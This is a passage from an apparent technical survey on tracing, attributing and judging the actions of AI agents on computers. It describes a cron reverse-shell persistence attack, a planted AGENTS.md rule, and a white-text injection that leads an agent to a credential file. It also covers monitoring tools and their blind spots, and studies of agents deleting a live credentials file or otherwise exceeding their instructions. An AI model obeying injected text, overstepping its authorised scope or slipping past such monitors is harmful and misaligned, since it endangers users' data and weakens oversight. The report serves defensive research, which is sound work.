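A thread is a sequence of instructions that can run at the same time as others in the same process. AgentLoupe stores the labels in kernel memory, indexed by the kernel's identifiers for files and sockets, so it doesn't alter the files. Every event it records includes the current label.

The new number for each prompt serves much the same purpose as Lee and colleagues' units. Each of the clerk's ten jobs would get its own label, even if one harness process handled them all. As long as the jobs didn't use each other's files, grouping the events by label would reduce the 660 links in the example to the 120 real ones.

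When jobs share files, AgentLoupe records a cross-reference instead of merging the jobs. Suppose job 7 opens a notes file that job 5 wrote. The rule for opening files would switch the process to label 5, and its later actions would appear under the wrong job. A guard stops an older label from replacing a newer one, so the process keeps label 7. A second guard blocks labels from other sessions. AgentLoupe still logs the attempted transfer in both cases, so an investigator can find the connection between the two jobs.

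### A connection an hour after the agent exits

Bao and colleagues tested the labels on an attack that uses cron, the service that runs scheduled jobs on Linux. A user asks the agent to install an hourly job. The agent writes a script, `payload.sh`, and adds a line to cron's schedule file, the crontab, to run it. The script opens a reverse shell, which connects to an attacker's machine and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

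With an invented label of 41, the chain looks like this:

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| The harness sends the request to the model | AgentLoupe assigns 41 |
| The agent's processes write `payload.sh` and the crontab line | Both files get 41 |
| The agent exits | The files keep 41 |
| An hour later, cron opens the crontab | cron gets 41 |
| cron starts a shell, which runs `payload.sh` | The shell gets 41 |
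| The shell opens a connection | The event contains 41 |

The shell doesn't descend from the harness, and an hour is far too long for a time window. AgentLoupe made the link because the label was still on the files. In the test, it recorded 165 log entries under a single chain, from the original request to the connection. The chain contained five exchanges with the model, so an investigator could use the label to find the request but would need the captured text to determine which of the five responses was responsible.

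### An instruction left for a later session

The other test used the standing rules in `AGENTS.md`. In one session, an agent added a rule to run a command that printed "hacked" in response to an ordinary query. In a later session, a user made an ordinary request and the agent silently ran the command.

The label on `AGENTS.md` passed to the second session when it opened the file. The user's request then started a new chain, and AgentLoupe recorded the old chain's number in a `related_chain_id` field. An investigator could start from the unexpected command, find the user's innocent request, and follow the cross-reference to the session that wrote the rule. If AgentLoupe had merged the chains, everything the second user did could have looked like part of the earlier session's work.

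Agents often reuse files from earlier sessions even when there is no attack. *Soei* (2026) examines 45 real coding-agent sessions and identifies 24 pairs in which content from one session appeared in another. A rule that linked sessions less than ten minutes apart found only 6 of the 24. In 95.5% of reuse cases, more than ten minutes had passed. The 24 pairs are also an estimate, because they come from comparing content, but the result supports putting the label on the file.

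### Labels that spread too far or disappear

The cron test also shows how dependence explosion could return. Under the rules Bao and colleagues describe, cron gets label 41 when it opens the crontab. It would then pass the label to every job it starts, including a nightly backup unrelated to the agent, and the backup program would put the label on every file it writes. Users can set labels to expire or exclude known sources of noise, but an expiry time short enough to protect the backup could also hide an attack scheduled for a week later. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that dependence explosion remains a risk, but they don't report what happened to other jobs on the test machine.

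Opening a file is also weak evidence that a program used its contents. Agent-Warden, the tool by Cui and colleagues, therefore passes on the mark only after a program has successfully read some data. But it deliberately accepts extra links elsewhere. For example, when a marked process exits, its parent gets the mark too, so that a short-lived helper can't break the chain. Agent-Warden slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. Its mark shows only that something is connected to an agent. The tool doesn't capture prompts, so an investigator would still have to find the request.

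AgentLoupe's starting label belongs to a thread, so if one thread in the harness handles several subagents, a command for one of them might inherit a label from another. Neither of Bao and colleagues' cases tests this.

Labels can also disappear. AgentLoupe keeps them in kernel memory, which a restart clears, and Bao and colleagues don't describe a way to save and restore them. People restart laptops often, so a job that the agent scheduled on Monday might run on Friday without a label. A file shared with another computer through a project would also lose its label.

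### A path is not a reason

Bao and colleagues call their links definitive, and the label settles some questions that timing leaves open. In the injected invoice run, Python would inherit the label of the clerk's request, and so would the events for the credential file and the outside connection, however long the script took. But the spreadsheet events would have the same label because, like a parent identifier in a transcript, it links an event to a request but not to the text that led to the event.

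Hossain and Haldar (2026) show the difference between a path and a cause in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*. They planted hostile text in agents' tasks and used the logs to trace paths from that text to later sensitive actions, such as sending an email. In the runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, they found 89 pairs of text and action linked by such paths, but none of the attacks succeeded. The paths existed because the agent had read the text and later acted, even though it hadn't obeyed the text.

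Evidence from inside the harness can narrow this down. For example, Agent-Sentry tracks where a tool call's arguments came from, which could connect the outside address in the script to the PDF that contained it.

### The cost and accuracy of labels

Bao and colleagues measured AgentLoupe's overhead on the same three tasks they used to time AgentSight. They also tested a version that captured events but didn't pass labels on.

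| Task | Slowdown with capture only | Slowdown with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code project | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | −0.1% | 7.7% |

Monitoring can't make a compiler faster, so differences of a fraction of a percent are noise. Passing on labels adds much more time, especially to compiling, which opens and writes many files. Even so, full monitoring added less than two seconds to a 23-second build, which most users would probably accept.

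Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe's labels create a false link or miss a real one. They tested it only on two attacks whose chains they already knew.

Measurements of related tools suggest that the errors could be substantial. In *MINOS*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a team of language-model agents to trace 14 recorded attacks backwards through provenance graphs. On average, the system found 92% of the relevant events, but 36% of the events it included were irrelevant. These figures don't measure AgentLoupe's accuracy, because MINOS performs a different task, searching an existing graph without labels for each prompt.

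AgentLoupe runs only on Linux, so it wouldn't help the clerk on Windows or a Mac. Wong and Chen's ExecWeave is more portable. It uses exact identifiers where they exist and otherwise looks for a process that matches the agent's command. If exactly one matches, ExecWeave adds a link and marks it as inferred. If several match, it adds no link, because blaming the wrong agent can do more damage than recording the cause as unknown.

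This caution works only if the list of candidates is complete. In Wong and Chen's tests, ExecWeave correctly selected neither of two matching processes. But when the record of the right process was missing, the wrong one could appear to be the only match. The portable collector makes such gaps likely because it checks for processes at intervals and can miss one that starts and ends between checks. It also increased the running time of three test workloads by 62.3% to 408.8%. Wong and Chen ran those tests on Linux and haven't yet measured whether the collector works as well on Windows and macOS.

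## Telling the agent's actions from the person's

A correct causal link may not show who acted. Suppose the agent writes `combine.py` and stops, and the clerk double-clicks the script an hour later. The spreadsheet it creates exists because of the agent's response, but the clerk ran the script. A monitor that relies on timing might also attribute the clerk's actions to the agent, for example if the clerk opens the credential file by hand to look up the bank password while the agent is reading invoices.

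Actor attribution means deciding whether a person, an agent or another program carried out an action. The account name in the system record isn't enough to tell them apart, because the clerk, the agent and any malware on the laptop may all be running under the clerk's account. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, points out that the agent has no principal, meaning no identity of its own that the system could attach permissions to. User requests, tool output and files can therefore all lead to actions with the user's full authority.

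If the clerk and the agent use different programs, process lineage usually shows which of them acted. Even then, it may not show who directed the agent, since malware may have written its prompt, as in the Nx attack. Gruber and Hilgert suggest also grading how far the user directed each action, using four categories: the user requested it directly, the agent derived it from an ambiguous request, the agent started it unprompted, or the evidence isn't good enough to tell.

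### When the agent presses Send

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to e-mail the finished spreadsheet to a manager, and the agent does so by operating the mail program on the clerk's screen. The clerk opened that program in the morning, so it isn't a descendant of the harness. The sensor records an ordinary mail program, under the clerk's account, connecting to a server that it contacts all day. It would record the same event if the clerk had sent the e-mail. AgentLoupe's labels wouldn't distinguish the two cases either, because the mail program would inherit the spreadsheet's label no matter who attached the file.

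An investigator would need evidence of the press itself. Windows sets a flag on simulated mouse and keyboard events, and a program that monitors input can read it. The flag doesn't identify the program that simulated the event, though, and macro tools simulate clicks too. An agent can also press a button without creating a mouse event for Windows to flag. *Tactile* (2026) describes a software layer for agents that operate desktop programs. The layer includes "native press actions" as well as clicks at a screen position. With a native press, the agent activates the button through the accessibility interface, which screen readers also use to read and operate other programs.

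The accessibility interface can also report what happens on the screen. On Windows, it produces an event when something activates a button. The event includes the button's name and position, the program's process ID and the time. It confirms that Send was pressed, but doesn't show whether the agent or the person pressed it.

Many agents take screenshots to decide where to click, and the screenshots may show the recipient and the attachment. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) notes that with Claude Code, the customer's own environment stores the screenshots, mouse actions and keyboard input. The clerk's employer could then collect them if the harness keeps them long enough.

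The agent's own action log is the only one of these records that connects the press to the agent. *Tactile* recommends that the log cover what the agent observed, selected, executed and verified. *Tactile* also gives each button or piece of text an identifier, so the log can name the Send button instead of listing coordinates. When the screen has no reliable structure, the agent can still click by sight.

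With invented times, the evidence for the e-mail might look like this:

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20:05.100 | Agent's action log | Press "Send" in the mail program |
| 14:20:05.130 | Accessibility events | "Send" button activated in the mail program |
| 14:20:05.400 | System record | Mail program connects to the mail server |

If the first row were missing and the agent's log were otherwise complete, that would probably mean the clerk pressed the button, although another program could have done it.

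### Joining clicks to system events

Investigators had reason to combine the last two rows of that table long before desktop agents existed. *UISCOPE* (Yang, Ma et al., 2020) describes an office worker who clicks a "Get iPad" button on a malicious page, where the attacker has placed an invisible bank-transfer button on top of it. The click sends company money to the attacker. The network record shows only that the browser contacted the bank, which would also fit an employee stealing the money. A record of the interface would show two buttons in the same position.

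UIScope, a Windows tool, collects accessibility events and system events and joins them with two rules. By default, it attributes a system event to the most recent interface event in the same program. This can go wrong during a download, which continues after the user clicks on something else. UIScope therefore attributes events on an already open file or connection to the part of the interface that was active when the program opened it.

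Yang and colleagues tested how well UIScope links system events to interface events on 12 programs with little background activity, including Outlook and Adobe Reader. Timing alone linked 97.41% of the system events to the right interface event, and both rules together linked 99.97%. Chrome was harder because web pages keep loading adverts and updates in the background. UIScope linked 94% to 96% of events correctly in tests with ten websites, and 87% to 92% in tests with thirty.

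AgentSight and AgentLoupe have no accuracy figures comparable to UIScope's. UIScope's figures measure how well it finds the click behind an event, but not whether it can tell who clicked. Yang and colleagues used an automation tool to operate the 12 programs, and UIScope treated the tool's clicks like a person's. UIScope also assumes that only one human action happens at a time. If the clerk and an agent were both working in the mail program, the clerk could click before an event caused by the agent's click, and UIScope could attribute the event to the clerk's click.

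*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines screen and system data for agents on Android phones. At each step, it saves a screenshot, the accessibility tree (a structured description of the screen), the agent's action and a summary of the system's state. The summary includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the sizes, owners and modification times of system files, which changes if an action alters a settings file, even when the screen stays the same. OS-Sentinel also searches the visible text for sensitive items such as card numbers, and uses a second model to judge the screen and the action in context. In the main tests, it flagged a run if either the fixed checks or the model found a problem.

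Sun and colleagues tested this on 204 recorded runs, half of them unsafe, and report improvements of 10% to 30% over existing methods on several measures. The pairing is useful because it records both the press and its hidden effect. But the runs came from an agent operating an emulator, so the researchers didn't have to separate the agent's actions from a person's. On the clerk's laptop, a changed fingerprint could come from the agent, the clerk or a software update.

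### A separate account for the agent

A company could avoid much of this work by giving the agent its own account. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced such accounts with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in Windows programs. The agent works in an agent workspace, a separate session with its own desktop, and the programs it operates there run under the agent's account.

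This solves the Send problem on the laptop. The mail program in the workspace would be a separate process under the agent's account, so the system record would show its connection to the mail server under that account. An investigator could identify the actor from that record without accessibility events or screenshots. If the agent signed in to the clerk's mailbox, the message would come from that mailbox, and the mail server might have no sign of the agent.

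Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) states that all of an agent's actions should be "observable and distinguishable from those taken by a user". The workspace may not fully achieve this goal, because the user can take over from the agent there. If the clerk took over and pressed Send, the program would presumably still be running under the agent's account, and the log would attribute the clerk's action to the agent.

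The account also gives the agent little access to the clerk's user folder beyond six common folders, such as Documents and Downloads. In newer preview versions, Windows prompts for consent before sharing those six. In the injected invoice run, the agent probably couldn't reach the credential file unless the clerk kept it in one of them.

Few companies can rely on these accounts yet. The setting is off by default, only an administrator can turn it on, and Microsoft's support page, last updated in December 2025, labels it a preview. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced a more general version for developers in June. This version runs an agent in a session with a distinct account and attributes everything the agent does there to that account. The account can be local or come from Entra, Microsoft's identity service for companies. This version was also an early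 preview, and its first release supports only non-interactive sessions, so it probably wouldn't suit an agent that has to click in a mail program.

Agents that a user starts in their own terminal, as programmers usually start Claude Code and Codex, still act as the user. Microsoft's toolkit has a lighter option for coding agents, called process isolation, which GitHub's command-line agent has adopted. Process isolation restricts the files and network addresses that generated code can reach, but it keeps the code within the user's environment and doesn't give the agent a separate account.

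Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* confirms that a coding agent runs in the user's session. It also says that Windows can tag the agent's processes and their access tokens, which record whose permissions each process has. As of November 2026, the page still put the next step in the future tense, saying that Entra "will help distinguish agent actions from human actions". A tag could distinguish the agent's shell from the clerk's, but a mail program the clerk had already opened presumably wouldn't have one.

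On Linux, administrators can already run an agent under a separate user account. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* recommends a stable identity of this kind but notes that Linux has no built-in notion of delegation for a specific goal. Logs of that account's activity would show that the agent opened the credential file, but not that the clerk had only asked it to combine invoices. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a richer identity, a signed credential that ties the agent to its developer, code, operator and the place where it runs. A protected component would hold the key and sign the record of the agent's actions, so the agent's code could never use the key directly.

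### Finding agents that nobody registered

A separate account helps only if someone sets the agent up to use it. Some employees install or write agents without telling the IT department. Agent Detector, the Windows scanner by Canale and Soulis, looks for these unsanctioned agents.

It combines six kinds of evidence: the names and signatures of programs, running processes, network connections, installed software, configuration files and traces of past use. On the test machine, Claude Code left all six. A short homemade Python agent left only two, a connection to Anthropic's servers and a shell among its child processes.

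That is why Canale and Soulis consider the destination of a connection so important. They describe a program's footprint as a pair (β, ι), where β is its behaviour, such as its process tree and the timing of its connections, and ι is the identity of the software and the services it contacts. Two programs with the same β and different ι are behavioural twins. If one is an agent and the other is not, any rule that uses only β must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about its twin.

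Their test agents were scripts that contacted real model services every five seconds with invalid keys and sent harmless commands to a shell. No model was choosing any actions. Each agent or ordinary program ran for eight seconds before a 24-second observation period, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. Canale and Soulis compared it with two rules that looked for a shell and an outgoing connection on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The results below count what each method flagged in most of the five runs:

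| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Ordinary programs flagged, of 9 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script interpreters with a shell and a connection | 9 | 4 | 69% | 75% |
| Any program with a shell and a connection | 10 | 4 | 71% | 83% |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Besides the three behavioural twins, both simple rules flagged `npm install`.

Agent Detector's perfect score on 21 cases is limited evidence of its accuracy. The 95% confidence intervals for its precision and recall both run from 74% to 100%. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program after it made mistakes on five of the cases, so those five were no longer independent tests. It identified one of the 12 agents only by a connection to Anthropic's servers, which the agent kept closing between calls, and it flagged a script with no tools on the same evidence. With administrator rights, which Agent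 Detector would have in normal use, it found 11 of the 12 agents.

The timing of the test also made detection easier. Agent Detector identifies some services, such as Anthropic's, by address ranges that the provider publishes. For services that share addresses with other websites, it depends on the DNS cache, where names last only a few minutes. The test scanned within seconds of starting each agent, but the installed program scans once an hour and would usually miss a long-running connection to one of these services. Agent Detector also missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary.

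Even a correct detection doesn't show whether the agent or the person performed a particular action. Agent Detector reports that a certain agent is present for a certain user. If a file disappeared, an investigator would know to consider the agent, but not whether it deleted the file. On the first author's laptop, a scan with administrator rights listed Cowork and Codex background services as active, although these run whether or not anyone is using the products.

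Agent Detector also shows the user a notice about unapproved agents and logs an event when the user accepts it. Canale and Soulis warn that any program running as the user could write the same event. An agent that operates the screen might also accept the notice on the clerk's behalf, so the log can't prove that a person read it.

### The argument that it is futile

Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. One of them, a software engineer who builds AI products, thought it was a mistake to look for technical differences between agents and people: "It will be futile to try and determine the differences between them." The engineer argued that agents increasingly use the same devices, channels and interfaces as people, and recommended monitoring agents with the methods that security teams already use against human attackers.

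Someone who has only the finished action usually can't tell whether the agent or the person took it. A mail server, for example, receives the same message whether the clerk or the agent pressed Send. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the evidence is often split between organisations. The service an agent contacts records what it did there, and the AI provider's logs identify the account and session, but neither organisation can easily find the matching record. In one incident, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems. OpenAI separately discovered unusual activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack.

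It is even harder to tell from the outside whether a person directed an agent. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) conjectures that no single post on Moltbook, a social network for agents, can show whether a person directed it. For any post an agent wrote on its own initiative, a person could have privately told an agent to write the same thing at the same time. An exception is a reply to an event that appears faster than any person could have typed the instruction.

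The argument is weaker where a monitor can collect evidence of how the action happened. Another expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring traffic to model providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". On a laptop, a sensor can also identify which process made the connection and what that process started next. This information would usually be enough to distinguish Claude Code's shell commands from the clerk's typing. The connection alone is weaker evidence, because it could also come from a chat program.

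Websites and apps can use the details of clicks and movements to help tell an agent from a person. *ActReal* (2026) lists the signals available to a phone app, including the time between actions, the length of each press and the path of a finger across the screen. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded browser agents on Wikipedia and Amazon and trained software to identify which of 14 models was behind each session. F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from about 45% to 96% for individual models. Random guessing would score about 7%. Random delays between actions made identification much harder until the researchers retrained the software on delayed sessions.

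That experiment began with sessions known to come from agents, so it didn't test whether a website could tell agents from people. The patterns also depended on the harness, so software trained on one harness did little better than chance on another. An employer couldn't assume that a pattern learned from one browser agent would identify a different agent in the clerk's mail program.

The engineer's advice works well for preventing damage. A rule can stop an unfamiliar program from uploading a bank password whether a person or an agent started the program. But if the password has already left the laptop, the company needs to know who acted to decide whether to discipline the clerk or investigate the agent.

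## What it means for an action to match the instruction

To decide whether an agent's action was wrong, an investigator needs a definition of when an action matches an instruction. Without one, the investigator may know that the agent opened the credential file and which request it was handling, and still not know whether that was wrong.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets three tests for whether an action matches the instruction, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The action must serve the user's instruction and not some other directive, such as text hidden in a web page. It must have no unauthorised or undesired consequences. And it must be reasonable to read it as contributing, directly or indirectly, to the user's task. The action doesn't have to be a good choice, so a script that crashes still matches if it was a genuine attempt at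 the task.

In the injected invoice run, reading the PDFs passes all three tests. Opening the credential file fails all three, because the directive came from the white text, the clerk never authorised the access, and opening the file doesn't help produce the spreadsheet. The command `python combine.py` both reads the PDFs and opens the credential file, so a single verdict on the command would be misleading. A reviewer has to judge the individual lines of the script or the separate system effects.

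Three people used these tests to label 2,264 actions for Ning and colleagues. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But most of the actions that didn't match the instruction came from successful attacks, and the researchers had deliberately inserted others. People would probably agree less often about everyday cases.

### Mismatches, violations, anomalies and harms

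A policy violation breaks a rule, an anomaly departs from what usually happens, and a harm damages someone. The theft in the injected run is all of these as well as a mismatch, but each can occur without the others:

| | Example |
|---|---|
| Mismatch only | A user asks which e-mails could be deleted, and the agent deletes a few old promotions itself |
| Policy violation only | Every Friday the clerk has the agent copy the spreadsheet to a personal USB stick, against company rules, and the stick never leaves a locked drawer |
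| Anomaly only | The clerk asks for totals in yen for the first time, and the agent connects to an exchange-rate site that is new to the company |
| Harm only | The clerk tells the agent to delete last year's drafts, as every January, and an auditor later needs one |

Whether the last example is a mismatch depends on how broadly one reads "undesired consequences". Nobody wanted the auditor's problem, so a broad reading would count every instruction a person later regrets as a mismatch by the agent. It makes more sense to ask what the person had authorised and wanted when the agent acted.

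An action can match the instruction and still violate policy. *MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on safety checks for phone agents, gives the example of a user who dictates a harassing message and names the recipient. The user has authorised the message, but sending it is still unsafe under the policy.

The e-mail example comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Each task specifies what counts as finishing the job and which actions go beyond it. The test environment didn't block those actions, because an agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to. Agents went beyond their instructions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In paired tasks, the rate was 17.9% when the extra action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, so a monitor that checked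 only for harm would miss many mismatches.

### An extra package, a file next door and a folder to tidy

The clerk did not ask for a software package, but the agent needs one to read the PDFs. Installing it serves the request, so whether the action matches the instruction depends on the consequences. Putting a copy in a temporary folder changes little, but replacing a version that another program relies on could break that program, and the clerk did not authorise that.

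*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a stricter standard for agents that handle e-mail, calendars and support tickets. It allows an unrequested change only when it is a mechanical by-product of a requested one, such as marking a message as read while replying to it. The install would need explicit approval under that standard. A company could reasonably adopt either standard, but its count of mismatches would depend heavily on which one it chose.

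Suppose one invoice refers to a credit note in a neighbouring folder. The clerk mentioned only "these invoices", but the total will be wrong without the credit note. Under the rule in *MobileGrail*, information that the agent finds during a task may fill in a missing detail but doesn't authorise additional operations. The agent can therefore use the invoice to identify which credit note to open, but a request in the invoice to forward the note wouldn't authorise the agent to do so.

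Whether reading a file matches the instruction also depends on what the file contains. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) counts an unauthorised action as out of scope only if it changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as the folder for SSH keys, so reading an ordinary credit note would not count. *AM-Bench* (2026) recommends that users separate permission to inspect a report from permission to open the records behind it, because agents seldom ask when the limits are unclear.

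Cleanup tasks are harder to judge. Qu and colleagues asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were clearly junk. A third file, `.env.old`, looked like a leftover but held the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted it. The deletion served the request and looked like progress, so only the test of consequences identifies it as a mismatch. A check for task completion would have recorded a success.

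A clear statement of scope can prevent some of this. In 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code the same job with and without a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. With GLM-4.6 as the model, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the paragraph and in none with it. The difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a larger set of scenarios that also varied other features of the task. *SNARE* (2026) reports similar overstepping on 19.51% of harmless tasks, across four agents and five models. Both studies used tasks designed to elicit overstepping, so it is probably less common in ordinary use.

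### When carrying out a harmless request does damage

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless but lead to damage when an agent carries them out. Two experts wrote 300 such tasks by hand, covering 12 kinds of harm and eight applications on a Linux desktop in a virtual machine. In 159 tasks, the danger is already in the environment, for example on a phishing page or in a fake pop-up. In the other 141, the agent's own actions create it, as when the agent forwards someone outside the company a document that contains passwords.

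Each agent attempted every task three times. A task counted against the agent if any attempt produced a concrete harmful outcome, such as submitting personal details to a phishing page. Opening the page did not count. For the 50 pop-up tasks, clicking the option to trust the pop-up was enough to count against the agent.

Most agents caused harm in more than 90% of the tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 73.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 48.0%. These figures would be lower for a single attempt. Both Claude models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the newest agents. The pattern of refusals may be more lasting. When the Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step, and they rarely reconsidered after starting work.

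Sonnet's rate rose to 92.7% when it worked under an orchestrator running GPT-5. To find out why, Ding and colleagues retested it on 43 tasks that it had refused alone but carried out under the orchestrator. Sonnet caused harm in 27.9% of them when given the user's original request and in 79.1% when given the orchestrator's list of subtasks. When it was asked to reconstruct the request from the subtasks and then followed that version, it caused harm in 86.1%. This is another reason to treat the person's own words, rather than the orchestrator's brief, as the instruction.

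These percentages don't measure mismatches. Forwarding the passwords is a mismatch, because the user presumably didn't want to reveal them. But in some harassment tasks, Opus read an abusive message and forwarded it as the user had asked. That action matches the instruction, and the objection to it is about policy.

In other tasks, both Claude models ran a project's setup script because its README recommended it. They had not read the code first, and nothing they had read revealed the danger. Ning and colleagues apply their tests before an action runs, when its consequences can only be predicted. An investigator with the system record can instead judge what the script did.

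### Deriving the permitted actions beforehand

A company can make the notion of a match checkable by turning the request into a list of permitted actions before the agent starts. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, do this with CSAgent, whose rules depend on both the action and the purpose behind it. For deleting a file, the rules might be:

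| Purpose | Conditions for deleting the file |
|---|---|
| Clear temporary files | It is in a temporary folder and old enough |
| Remove a specific file | The request names it, and the system doesn't depend on it |
| Organise many files | It is a verified duplicate or outdated, and a recent backup exists |

During development, a language model drafts the purposes and rules, and developers can correct them. When a request arrives, a model selects the purposes that fit, and ordinary code checks the rules before each action. Gong and colleagues prefer to write the rules in advance because models are inconsistent. When they had a model generate rules for the same function several times, the results had an average similarity of only about 0.76, even on the setting meant to minimise variation.

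If a request fits none of the listed purposes, CSAgent asks the user or has the agent plan again. When a vague request fits several, CSAgent chooses the purpose whose description is most similar to the request. It could therefore apply the rules for organising files to "Tidy up this folder" without asking whether the user meant only the temporary files.

CSAgent blocked 99.36% of attacks on average across three benchmarks, with 6.83% more delay and a 9.33% drop in completed tasks. The drop was larger on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, where agents under attack completed 53.75% of their tasks without protection and 35.48% with it. CSAgent treats websites and e-mail as untrusted, so it blocked many legitimate actions that depended on them. The test also ended each task at the first failed check, whereas a real user could have approved the action and continued.

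*Who Grants the Agent Power?* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentSentry, which creates temporary permissions for each task. It converts the request into a structured description, selects matching rules from templates and blocks everything the rules don't explicitly allow. It revokes the permissions when the task ends. In the paper's example, a user asks a phone agent to register for an app. AgentSentry lets the agent read e-mails from the app's domain to get a verification code, but not send any. If one of those e-mails contains a hidden instruction to forward private messages, the agent can't carry it out.

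That example, on an Android emulator, is the only test Cai and colleagues report. They don't explain what AgentSentry does with a vague request. Its templates would have to be either narrow, which could block the clerk's package install, or broad, which would let an attacker do more.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026), a separate system spelled with a hyphen, learns what is normal from an agent's past runs instead of from written rules. For every tool call, it records whether each argument came from the user's prompt, a trusted source such as the user's contacts, or an untrusted one such as an incoming e-mail. The agent reports these sources itself, so Agent-Sentry checks some of them against the text the agent had read.

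A classifier then compares the sequence of calls and the sources with past runs, and allows the call, blocks it or passes it on for further checks. Agent-Sentry first checks whether sensitive values in the call, such as account numbers, have appeared in legitimate runs or come from trusted sources. Only the remaining calls go to a language model, which compares them with the user's request. On AgentDojo and a related benchmark, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. On a larger set that Sequeira and Iqbal created, the figures were 96.8% and 96.4%, and only 3.1% of decisions needed the language model.

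Most of Agent-Sentry's decisions are therefore closer to detecting anomalies than to checking whether an action matches the instruction. This can work well for an agent with a narrow job, which is what Sequeira and Iqbal designed it for. But a general desktop agent would take many legitimate actions that have no precedent.

Sequeira and Iqbal exclude ambiguous requests such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices. If the user names the file that contains the bill, the language model can decide whether a new account number fits the request. But an accounts clerk could easily receive a fake invoice that looks genuine and contains the attacker's account number, and Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the model won't reliably detect it.

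### Having a model judge each action

The alternative is to wait until the agent proposes an action and ask a language model whether it fits the instruction, as Claude Code's auto mode also does. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) first extracts a list of goals from the user's messages. It then extracts every instruction in the agent's plans, tool calls and tool results, and scores each from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each goal. If an instruction's scores add up to zero, Task Shield tells the agent what is wrong and, if the instruction is a tool call, blocks it. An agent that offers to post a summary on social media when the user asked only for the summary would fail this check, although posting it might do no harm.

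The graded scores allow for vague requests. If a user asks the agent to share "the project budget" without giving the file's location, searching recent files gets a medium score as a reasonable attempt. Task Shield can also accept goals that become concrete only during the task. If the user says "Complete my to-do list tasks", the items on the list become legitimate work, so anyone who can add an item might be able to direct the agent.

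Task Shield checks only whether an action contributes to a goal and does not separately check the action's consequences, so deleting `.env.old` could score well as a contribution to tidying up.

DeAction, the tool by Ning and colleagues, also checks an action's consequences. A quick check approves actions that are clearly normal steps in the task, such as opening the e-mail program to send an e-mail. Anything else gets a longer analysis, in which the model searches the screen for planted instructions, interprets the action, predicts its effects and compares them with the user's goal. To save time, DeAction summarizes each earlier step in about 41 tokens, compared with over 1,000 for a screenshot.

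If DeAction finds a mismatch, it returns its explanation to the agent, which proposes another action. Because the explanation doesn't go to the user, DeAction can't determine which of two readings the user meant. A vague request mostly leads to more long analyses, because fewer actions are clearly normal steps. Ning and colleagues found that some of DeAction's errors came from judging relevance to the task too narrowly.

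### Do instructions settle enough?

All of these systems rely on a request containing enough information to judge an action, but it may not. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and doesn't specify whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) distinguishes three things a request can leave open: the action, its object, and how far-reaching its effects may be.

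Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* that instructions unavoidably leave some constraints unstated, because listing them all would defeat the purpose of using ordinary language. In their example, a user wants a login account with limited privileges, and the agent turns on password logins for the whole machine. If an instruction fits several actions equally well, a monitor that flags one of them as a mismatch may only be guessing what the user meant, as the agent did.

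A reviewer doesn't need to judge most steps, although the objection is right about them. The clerk doesn't care what order the agent reads the invoices in or what it names the script. The reviewer can concentrate on steps that are hard to undo, affect other people or systems, or involve sensitive data. If the request doesn't make clear whether the agent may take one of those steps, the agent should have asked, so the reviewer doesn't have to guess what the clerk meant.

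Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, turn this idea into a standard. Every action rests on assumptions. For example, cancelling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that there is only one. An agent may act only if, for each assumption, it has seen that the assumption holds, the user has settled the question, or it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. Agency law similarly holds that a human agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily isn't authorised to act on it. An investigator applying the standard can check the transcript for what the agent had seen and asked before it acted.

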